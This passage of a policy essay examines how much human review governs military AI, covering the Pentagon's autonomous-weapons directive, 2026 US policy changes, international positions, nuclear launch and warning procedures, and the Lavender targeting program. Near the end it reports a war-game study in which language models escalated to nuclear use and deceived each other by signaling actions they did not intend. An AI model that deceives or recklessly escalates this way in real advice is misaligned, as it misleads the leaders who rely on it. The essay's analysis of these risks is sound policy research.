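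The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate" has never had a clear definition. The US government defended the vagueness in an August 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva. It argued that no single level of judgment suits every situation, and that people can exercise judgment through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, even if they don't manually control it.

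Some flexibility makes sense because a ship under missile attack and a drone over a city need different rules. A single fixed standard would probably be too slow for the ship or too loose for the city. But someone still has to define what the standard requires in each case. Otherwise, an officer who approved a patch of forest as a target area in the morning and an officer who watched each target on video can both claim to have exercised appropriate judgment, and an inspector has no basis for disagreeing with either.

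The directive also requires the weapon to complete an attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else to end the attack or get more input from an operator. For example, if a commander sends a drone to search a five-kilometer box for an hour, it must not still be searching after two. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and the armed services must certify that operators have had the right training. These rules limit how much an advance approval can cover, but they don't require anyone to look at what the drone finds inside the box.

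### Three officials and a waiver

The "senior review" that the directive requires covers a type of weapon. Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.

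In the first review, the officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps the weapon within limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, tests must have shown that it performs reliably under realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to fool it. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what the officials approved.

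This procedure is serious and may prevent more deaths than a tired operator with a veto would. But the officials finish it before anyone has chosen a target, so they give at most very general advance approval for the strikes that follow.

Many weapons do not need the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt unless the military intends them to act autonomously in some mode. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. The 2023 revision extended this exemption to the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

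The defensive exemptions apply only when the target is equipment, which the directive calls "materiel". An aircraft counts as equipment even with people inside, so a Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 in this sort of defense.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. The 2012 version said that such a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version leaves those words out, but the armed services have a separate duty to carry out legal reviews, which the waiver clause does not mention. The most natural reading is that an urgently needed weapon could skip review by the three officials but would still need a legal review.

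People outside the Pentagon can't easily check how well this works. The department's buyers have to document why a weapon is exempt, and a working group advises on doubtful cases only when someone asks. Officials repeatedly declined to name weapons that had gone through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming. The fiscal 2026 defense act does require the department to notify Congress of waivers, a provision the Institute for Law & AI lists among the act's notable AI measures.

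### The claim that a human is always in the loop

The words "in the loop" do not appear in Directive 3000.09, but Pentagon officials cite it as though it required a human in the loop. In a June 2026 statement to reporters, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that established policies include "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also cited the directive for the department's position that an operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities.

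The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, sets out how officials may approve weapons that need no human in the loop once they are active. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

The official may have counted a human as in the loop whenever someone decides to switch the weapon on. Someone always makes that decision, so the statement would be true of practically every weapon in service, whether or not anyone looked at the target. Or the official may have been describing practice, which can be stricter than policy. But the armed forces have operated air defenses with automatic modes, such as Aegis and Patriot, for decades.

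"Critical operational decisions" is another loose phrase, because the directive doesn't list them. An officer could reasonably leave out routine strikes and shots fired in self-defense. The captain of the *Vincennes* thought he was firing in self-defense, so a decision like his could be left out.

### Software that recommends targets

On a plain reading, the directive does not cover a decision-support system such as Maven. The 2023 text excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems", which the 2012 version did not explicitly exclude. Both versions also exclude autonomous cyber tools, so neither would govern an automated cyberattack on a power grid, even though launching one might well be a strategic decision.

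A weapon that cues possible targets to its operator is a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive's rules on testing, training and clear controls apply to it. If the same algorithm runs on a server at headquarters and sends its suggestions to a pilot with an ordinary guided bomb, the exclusion means those rules do not apply to the algorithm, even though it may influence far more strikes there.

Some of this software could arguably count as part of a weapon system, which the Pentagon's dictionary defines as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel needed to use them. A program that sends fire orders to artillery could be related equipment. The argument gets weaker the further the software is from the weapon, and it hardly applies to a program that only ranks buildings.

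Decision-support software is still subject to other rules. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from personnel, and the law of war and the usual target approval procedures apply whatever software the staff use. None of these rules specifies how long an officer should spend on a recommendation or whether she has to open the video. Directive 3000.09 is also little help in determining whether people actually review Maven's suggestions.

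### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued several memoranda on AI. The main one called for an "AI-first" warfighting force. It started a project to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain, and set up a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, although the directive has its own waiver procedure. The memorandum also told officials to put permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days.

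That clause was at the center of a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using on classified networks. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Anthropic refused to drop its conditions. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. The Pentagon has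 a point that elected governments, not companies, should set military policy. But "any lawful use" rules out very little use of autonomous weapons, because no US statute bans them and the directive lets officials approve them.

On June 5, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of the directive after that. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

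NSPM-11 contains little that could serve as a rule on human review. Its only mention of human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. The sentence that makes commanders accountable concerns obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not the choice of targets. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An investigation after a strike could arguably satisfy that definition. The memorandum also seeks to prevent any company from disabling or restricting an AI system that troops depend on, and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

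Critics objected quickly. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days left time for proper analysis. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations. Covering targeting recommendations would take the directive well beyond its present scope. He also warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents with hastily fielded systems, and that allies could then restrict American access to their bases and airspace.

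Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, and that the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology. But he thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions to use force.

The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The fiscal 2024 defense act requires the department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members of Congress could know about a revision that the public has not seen.

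The Pentagon has begun reorganizing before new rules are in place. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A November 30 memo set October 1, 2027, as the date for it to begin operating. The command's mission statement emphasizes speed, scale and low cost, as quoted in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

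### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress could make human judgment a legal requirement through the annual defense authorization act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 act on June 10. The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate human judgment, whereas Directive 3000.09 requires designs that *allow* it. The department could then be in breach if an operator never looked at the screen, even if the weapon's design met the directive's requirement.

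According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, and end an attack. The system would need fail-safes that return it to manual control and would have to give its controllers adequate monitoring data. These requirements are useful, but they mostly describe a human on the loop. A supervisor could have all of this equipment and still lack the time or evidence to judge any one target.

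The draft also refers to "ultimate human responsibility". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces the phrase to a provision from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. A commander can bear that responsibility for a hundred strikes without having examined any of them.

NOTUS reports that the draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This is the most important clause for decision-support software because it would cover programs that the directive leaves out. But NOTUS also found that the text does not explain what such judgment would look like, so the existing vagueness would apply to more systems.

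The Senate Armed Services Committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and its summary says the bill would permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The bill would also write the existing senior review into statute, making it harder for a later secretary to abolish. The Pentagon's operational testing office would do much of the checking, but the administration has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds.

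One bill before the U.S. Congress in 2026 defines autonomous weapons more broadly than the directive does. The bill covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, while the directive's phrase is "select and engage". Under the bill's wording, a weapon system that only identified targets would count as autonomous even if a person made every decision to fire. The House Armed Services Committee had its own proposed section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

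Negotiators then produced a compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated December 8. Its research title has sections on operational autonomy for uncrewed surface vessels and on drone-centered reconnaissance units. It is unconfirmed whether the compromise kept the Senate committee's rules on human judgment. Myers (2026), in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*, described the compromise as a draft on December 9 and focused on how it would limit Hegseth. The Senate framework is best treated as a proposal, and the 2023 directive is still the public policy that applies to commanders.

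### Britain, NATO, China and the Political Declaration

Other governments use similar language. Britain set out its position in a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. In 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. China has explained its view in papers for the UN talks.

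| Standard | What a commander must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Use the weapon with appropriate care and only as approved | Pentagon officials, before the weapon enters service |
| British policy | Keep a degree of human involvement that suits the context | The Ministry of Defence and its lawyers |
| NATO principles | Use appropriate judgment and care, with a person clearly responsible | Mostly the member states themselves |
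| Political Declaration | Take appropriate care and understand the system's limits | Each state's own senior officials |
| China's position | Keep the weapon under human control and be able to stop it | No outside body |

Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The policy paper gives two examples of what this could mean. A person might supervise the weapon in real time, or might control it by setting its operational parameters. The second amounts to approval in advance, so a commander who draws a box on a map and sets a time limit may have done enough. In 2023 a House of Lords committee criticized the government for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes it hard to tell when the policy applies. An internal 2024 directive on dependable AI covers decision-support software as well as weapons, and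 requires parts of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI.

NATO's principles also apply to AI in general, and so to the version of Maven that the alliance bought in 2025. Their wording on "judgment and care" closely follows the AI principles that the Pentagon adopted the year before NATO adopted its own. NATO's principles require that users be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO set up a review board in 2022 to help apply the principles, but the board does not inspect strikes by member states.

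Unlike Directive 3000.09, the Political Declaration names automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. States that endorse the declaration should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand the systems' limits and to reduce this bias. Because the declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, it comes closest of these texts to addressing the problem of an officer who approves whatever the screen shows. However, it has no legal force and no procedure for checking whether the training has been done.

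China's position may be the most permissive, though it sounds the strictest. Its diplomats have supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which they described in a 2022 paper as lethal, operating without human control throughout a mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in their effects, and able to learn and expand their own abilities in unexpected ways. A weapon apparently needs all five features to be unacceptable, and few militaries would want one that had them all. A weapon that searched for its own targets all day would fall outside the ban if an operator could switch it off, even if the operator never did.

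### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. Progress has been slow, partly because decisions require consensus, so a single government can block them.

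On November 21, 2026, the governments agreed to start developing international rules. Experts now have two years to draft a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

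Much of the argument has been over whether to require human "judgment" or human "control", and earlier drafts used both words. American diplomats have long preferred "judgment". The difference matters for review because a commander can exercise judgment once, before launch, while "control" suggests she can still affect what the weapon does afterward. Neither requirement by itself would oblige her to examine the evidence for each target.

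The agreement in November does not yet require anything of commanders, and there is no inspector. States that have ratified the 1977 protocol must already check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but they do the checks themselves and need not publish the results. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets, so a treaty on those terms would not cover decision-support software.

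## Nuclear launch and other decisions by national leaders

Several nuclear powers have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, a firmer promise than most have made about conventional strikes. In the United States, the president makes this decision and needs no one's consent. But the president would learn of incoming missiles through sensors, software and a short conference call, and the promises differ in how much of that process they cover.

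### From warning to launch

A land-based missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps 10 to 15. The table uses the 30-minute case. The times are approximate because they come from accounts by former officers and officials, and the current procedures are secret.

| Minutes after launch | What people do | What software has done by then |
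|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Satellite operators get the first alert | Separated the heat of rocket engines from sunlight and fires |
| 2 to 5 | Officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, judge whether the alarm is real | Estimated how many missiles there are and where they will land |
| 5 to 10 | Radar crews look for the missiles, and officers brief the president | Matched radar tracks with the satellite data |
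| 10 to 20 | The president decides | Helped planners match weapons to targets, months earlier |
| 20 to 25 | Missile crews check the order and fire | Relayed the coded order |

NORAD's officers mostly work with tracks and counts that software has produced. They guard against mistakes by comparing satellite data with radar data, because the two systems fail in different ways. Sunlight can cause a false alarm on an infrared satellite but not on a radar. In October 1960 the rising moon caused a false alarm on a new radar in Greenland, but it would not cause one on an infrared satellite because the moon gives off no rocket exhaust.

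This comparison doesn't help if the fault is in the computers that combine the data. On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers could rule out an attack only because they could bypass the computers and contact the radar and satellite stations directly, where crews saw no missiles. This took about six minutes, and fighters had already taken off by then.

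If NORAD considers an attack real, the president joins the call. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied these procedures for decades, thought the briefing might last as little as 30 seconds. The president can then choose from options that planners have prepared, and reads a code from a card to prove the order is genuine. The Pentagon's command center sends the crews a coded message of about 150 characters. In each underground launch center, two officers compare the message with codes from a safe and turn their keys. A launch normally requires crews in two centers. Land-based missiles could leave within about five minutes of the president's decision.

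Launch crews check that an order is authentic, but not whether it is justified. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for the job, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

The president decides about one specific launch, before it happens, and has full authority to refuse. Whether the president examines any evidence is less clear. A NORAD rating of "high confidence" only restates the conclusion. But if the president asks whether radars also detect the missiles, the answer could show that the satellite data are wrong, so that question might be just enough to turn an approval into a direct review. NORAD's officers have more evidence to examine. They cannot veto a launch, but they can stop most false alarms by rating them false before the president has to act.

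The deadline is partly a choice. Incoming warheads could destroy missiles in their silos, but US submarines at sea would survive, so a president could wait for the first explosion and still retaliate. Giving up the option of launching on warning would probably improve human review more than any rule about AI, though it would mean accepting that the land-based missiles might be destroyed. The deadline applies only to retaliation. A president considering using nuclear weapons first could take days to decide, and the warning system would play no part.

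### What governments have promised since 2022

In June 2022, Britain promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. That summer, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review in October, committing to keep a human "in the loop" for such actions. Members of Congress quoted that passage in a 2023 bill, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, which is archived in AGORA.

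"Informing" is the most important word in the three governments' promise because it covers the NORAD officer as well as the president. But none of the three governments defined which actions are "critical", and an officer can be involved and still pass on whatever the computer shows.

The first version of the Political Declaration on military AI, from February 2023, contained nearly the same clause. The revised text, which other states began to endorse that November, omitted it.

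In October 2024 the Biden administration issued Memorandum 25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. An accompanying framework prohibited government agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This turned the 2022 promise into an instruction to agencies, though a later president could withdraw that instruction.

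Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima the next month and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time China had joined the United States in such a statement. The statement was narrower than the American framework because it covered only the decision itself, not warning or advice. The two leaders set up no way to check compliance.

Congress took a different approach in December 2024, in section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense act. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, archived in AGORA, supports using AI to strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient, but calls for "particular care". It also establishes a US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Turning a key and verifying a code are both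 positive human actions, but they come after the president has decided.

In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode welcomed the section as allowing AI in early warning while keeping final authorization under human control. The section's text clearly supports this reading on early warning but is vaguer on authorization, because Congress assumed the president would decide and did not require anyone to check what the president was told. Congress also used the word "should" and attached no penalty.

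In late 2025, more than 110 states voted in the UN General Assembly for a non-binding resolution urging human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already made much the same promise in 2022, so its vote is weak evidence that it wants machines to make launch decisions.

### What replaced the 2024 framework

No public text has replaced the framework's nuclear clause. When President Trump signed NSPM-11 in June 2026, he rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which on any natural reading includes the framework. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, and EPIC complained that it had no comparable list of prohibited uses.

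A secret replacement may exist. The White House ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, due within 90 days. It also ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems, due by the same date, that would stay as close as appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules are unlikely to cover missile warning, so a replacement is more likely to be in the annex.

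Section 1638 is still law, and the president's sole authority does not depend on either memorandum, so the change probably makes little difference to who orders a launch. It could make more difference to warning. Until June 2026, an agency that let software take over the NORAD officers' judgment would have broken a written prohibition. Now the main public obstacles are the joint statement with Britain and France and the posture review, both promises that a previous administration made in 2022.

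Congress may fill part of the gap. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a ban on using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that the decision to launch should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". The Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, covering any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) summarized this as essentially a ban on using AI or autonomous technology to launch nuclear weapons. The committee's wording is narrower because it covers only the decision, and it needs to be, since a missile steers itself after launch.

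Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to go further and ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the committee left this out, according to the Arms Control Association. The U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026), published by her office, classifies any use of AI relating to nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence", which would also cover warning networks.

It is unconfirmed whether the compromise text that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on December 8 still contains the ban on AI launch decisions.

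| Text | The decision to launch | Warning and advice | Carrying out the order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 2022 | Human control | Human involvement in critical actions | Human involvement in critical actions | Political promise |
| US framework, 2024 | Human in the loop | Human in the loop for critical actions | Human in the loop for critical actions | Rescinded |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Human control | Not covered | Not covered | Political promise |
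| Section 1638, 2024 | Assumes the president decides | Welcomes AI, with care | Positive human actions | Law, without penalties |
| NSPM-11, 2026 | No public rule | No public rule | No public rule | In force |
| Senate draft, 2026 | No AI | Not covered | Not covered | Proposal |

### What a ban on launch decisions leaves out

Suppose one program reports 200 incoming missiles, another recommends a response, and a third chose the targets for that response last spring. The president listens for a minute and approves the response. This would comply with the Senate draft because a person made the decision, even though the president has no way to find out whether the 200 missiles are a software error.

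Banning AI from warning systems would deal with this case directly, but it would be hard to do. Computers have processed warning data since the 1960s, and nobody could sort raw infrared signals by eye in a minute. A ban that covered only machine learning would have to separate it from the older software around it. It would probably be more practical to require a person to compare the output with data from a second kind of sensor before the alarm reaches the president, and that rule wouldn't need a definition of AI.

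There is a good argument for allowing AI in warning systems. It might recognize sunlight on clouds more reliably than older software does, leaving fewer false alarms for tired officers to catch. It might also detect an attack sooner and give the president more time. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. Engineers would have to train and test the system on missile tests, space launches and simulations, so its performance in a real attack would remain partly a guess.

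Targeting is different because planners prepare the president's options long before any crisis, so officers could study the evidence for each target over weeks. Human review would be less of a burden here than anywhere else in the process. It would also catch errors that the president cannot, since nobody can review a target list in ten minutes. That makes Gillibrand's proposal more useful than it may seem, although a ban on AI goes further than requiring someone to check its output.

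A ban on AI advice would be the hardest to enforce. An adviser could ask a chatbot to summarize the intelligence, edit the result and read it out on the call, and the president might never learn that it came from a chatbot.

### Petrov, Perimeter and Eisenhower's instructions

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning center south of Moscow when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. It then reported four more and rated the information as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. A new type of satellite had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines.

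He doubted the warning because five missiles made little sense as a surprise attack, the satellites were new and he did not trust them, and colleagues who watched the optical picture saw nothing. He had to judge without the ground radars, which could not yet have seen any missiles. He later said he had not been sure.

Petrov's job was to inform the people who could launch missiles or forbid a launch. He had no power to do either himself. If the Soviet Union had replaced him with a program that passed on every alarm rated highly reliable, it would still have complied with the Senate draft's ban and the statement by Biden and Xi, because a Soviet leader would still have made the decision. The "informing" clause from 2022 would have kept a person in his post. A different officer might have reported an attack, but Soviet leaders would probably have wanted confirmation from radar before acting.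 The case is therefore better evidence for keeping an independent check on warnings than for the common claim that one man prevented a nuclear war.

Perimeter, often nicknamed the Dead Hand, is a Soviet system that entered service in the mid-1980s and was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. According to retired Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the missiles. Designers had considered a fully automatic version without these officers, but the military rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in operation.

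Perimeter would satisfy a rule that only people may decide to launch, because of the officers in the bunker, but it is uncertain how much they would decide. They would know that the conditions were met, but perhaps not who had attacked or whether the war was already over, and it is unclear whether they were allowed to refuse. If they could only carry out the procedure, the leader approved the launch in advance by switching the system on, and nobody would review the launch itself. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Perimeter, argued in its favor that leaders who felt sure of retaliation would be under less pressure to launch on a warning that might be false.

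In 1957 President Eisenhower gave advance approval for commanders to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. By the end of 1959 several senior US commanders held instructions that let them do so if an attack left no time or no way to reach the president. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander who faced major Soviet action and couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

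Eisenhower's delegation involved no AI, so every rule in the table about machines would have allowed it, but Slotkin's principle that the decision belongs solely to the commander in chief, taken literally, would have forbidden it. Although Eisenhower reviewed nothing specific in advance, a general, unlike a drone, could still have examined a great deal of evidence when the time came and decided not to fire. The danger was that someone other than the elected leader would make the choice, perhaps with only a local view of the war.

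Each new British prime minister writes a letter for the commander of every missile submarine, to be read only if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter may order retaliation, forbid it, or leave the choice to the commander. Although the prime minister writes it without knowing anything about the attack, the arrangement is apparently compatible with "human political control" at all times.

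### AI advice to leaders in a crisis

The promises in the table cover only nuclear weapons, but leaders decide on conventional force much more often. On March 19, 2003, President Bush and his advisers spent over three hours discussing a report from CIA informants that Saddam Hussein was at a farm outside Baghdad. Bush questioned the advisers and could have refused the strike, but he approved it, opening the war ahead of schedule. This was about as direct as a president's review gets, yet the report was wrong. Saddam was not there, and American investigators later found no sign of the bunker where he was supposedly hiding.

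A language model might have helped that evening by listing ways the informants could be mistaken, or it might have produced a persuasive summary that hid the doubts. No public rule would stop a president from relying on such a summary to start a conventional war. The main evidence on how language models reason in a crisis comes from simulations.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* describes the two fictional states as loosely based on the Cold War, one of them ahead in technology but weaker militarily. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) reports 21 games with 329 turns in all. The games involved border disputes, scarce resources and threats to a regime's survival. On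 each turn, the models could choose from actions ranging from surrender and diplomatic protest to full strategic nuclear war. They wrote about 780,000 words in total explaining their choices.

At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. Three quarters of the games escalated to threats to use strategic weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a press release from Payne's university, gives 95 percent as the share of games with nuclear threats. But Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports actual use, as does Payne's own summary, quoted in Belshaw's *It's so over*. Claude was the most successful player, winning 67 percent of its games.

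The models also tried to deceive each other by signaling actions they did not intend to take. Payne saw little sign of horror at the prospect of nuclear war, even though he had reminded the models what it would mean. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply under a deadline, which is worrying because a president has ten minutes to decide. In comments quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), the nuclear scholar Tong Zhao suggested that models may not understand "stakes" as people do.

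The 95 percent describes how the models played a game and should not be read as a forecast. The models had only the information the game provided, the game had winners, and nobody died. Much newer models have since come out and may behave differently. Payne's study also had no human players for comparison, and people can be reckless in war games too. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared simulated teams with 214 national security experts playing in teams, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Small changes to the scenario considerably affected the simulated teams, which could be more aggressive than the human ones.

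Payne's models also made the decisions themselves, whereas a model in real use would more likely advise a leader. A bad recommendation does no harm if the leader examines and rejects it. But in a crisis, the leader may have time to read only the recommendation. If the same program has also summarized the intelligence and ranked the options, everything on the page will support its conclusion, however carefully the leader reads. To review the decision directly, a leader needs at least some of the underlying reports, and preferably an adviser who has read them without the program's help.

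### Too few launches to count

Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, both times in August 1945, so a percentage of launch decisions made without direct human review would mean almost nothing. An order of July 25 listed four Japanese cities as targets and required the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. On August 9 a bomber crew headed for Kokura, could not see the target through cloud and smoke, and bombed Nagasaki instead. President Truman made no separate decision about Nagasaki, and the next day he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission.

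The unreviewed share of the two attacks is zero if the July order counts as a direct review of both, 50 percent if it counts as a review of Hiroshima but only as advance approval for Nagasaki, and 100 percent if choosing from a list of cities counts as advance approval in both cases. None of these figures would help predict what a president would do after a warning from NORAD.

False alarms are far more common. A 1980 Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 alarms over 18 months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate whether an attack was under way. None led to a launch. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can rule out a rate higher than about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, which here is 3/147, or 2 percent. At about 98 such alarms a year, a 2 percent rate would mean two mistaken launches every year, so 147 alarms without a launch are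 not very reassuring on their own. The decades since show that the true rate is much lower. The calculation also assumes that alarms are independent and alike, but they are not, and most were easy to dismiss.

It is more useful to study in detail the few alarms that went further. Investigators can ask what the officers looked at, how long they took, and who heard about the alarm before someone rejected it. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused NORAD's screens to show missile counts that kept changing, which made officers suspicious. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Accounts differ on how close he came to using it.

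Exercises can test behavior that real alarms rarely test, such as whether a leader asks what a second sensor shows when a briefing sounds certain. Organizers could feed in convincing data for a fake attack and record which information each person opened before answering. However, leaders seldom take part in such exercises, and those who do usually know that the attack is simulated.

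## Human approval of AI-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

In Israel's war in Gaza and the US war with Iran, officials said that people approved the strikes, while software helped find targets much faster than people could have alone. Neither military has published records of what its reviewers looked at, so much of the evidence comes from soldiers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

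### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli program that estimates whether someone belongs to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to how many characteristics of a militant they had. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. Fortune (2024) summarized the investigation but could not verify the officers' accounts.

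The officers said that early in the war the army let them adopt Lavender's list without checking why a person was on it or looking at the raw intelligence. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Officers could often tell whether the person was male from a recording of their voice.

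A voice recording could show that the machine was wrong, but only about the target's sex. According to Abraham, Lavender also marked police officers, civil defense workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Every man among them would have passed the check. An officer approved each of these men individually, but the approval was nominal.

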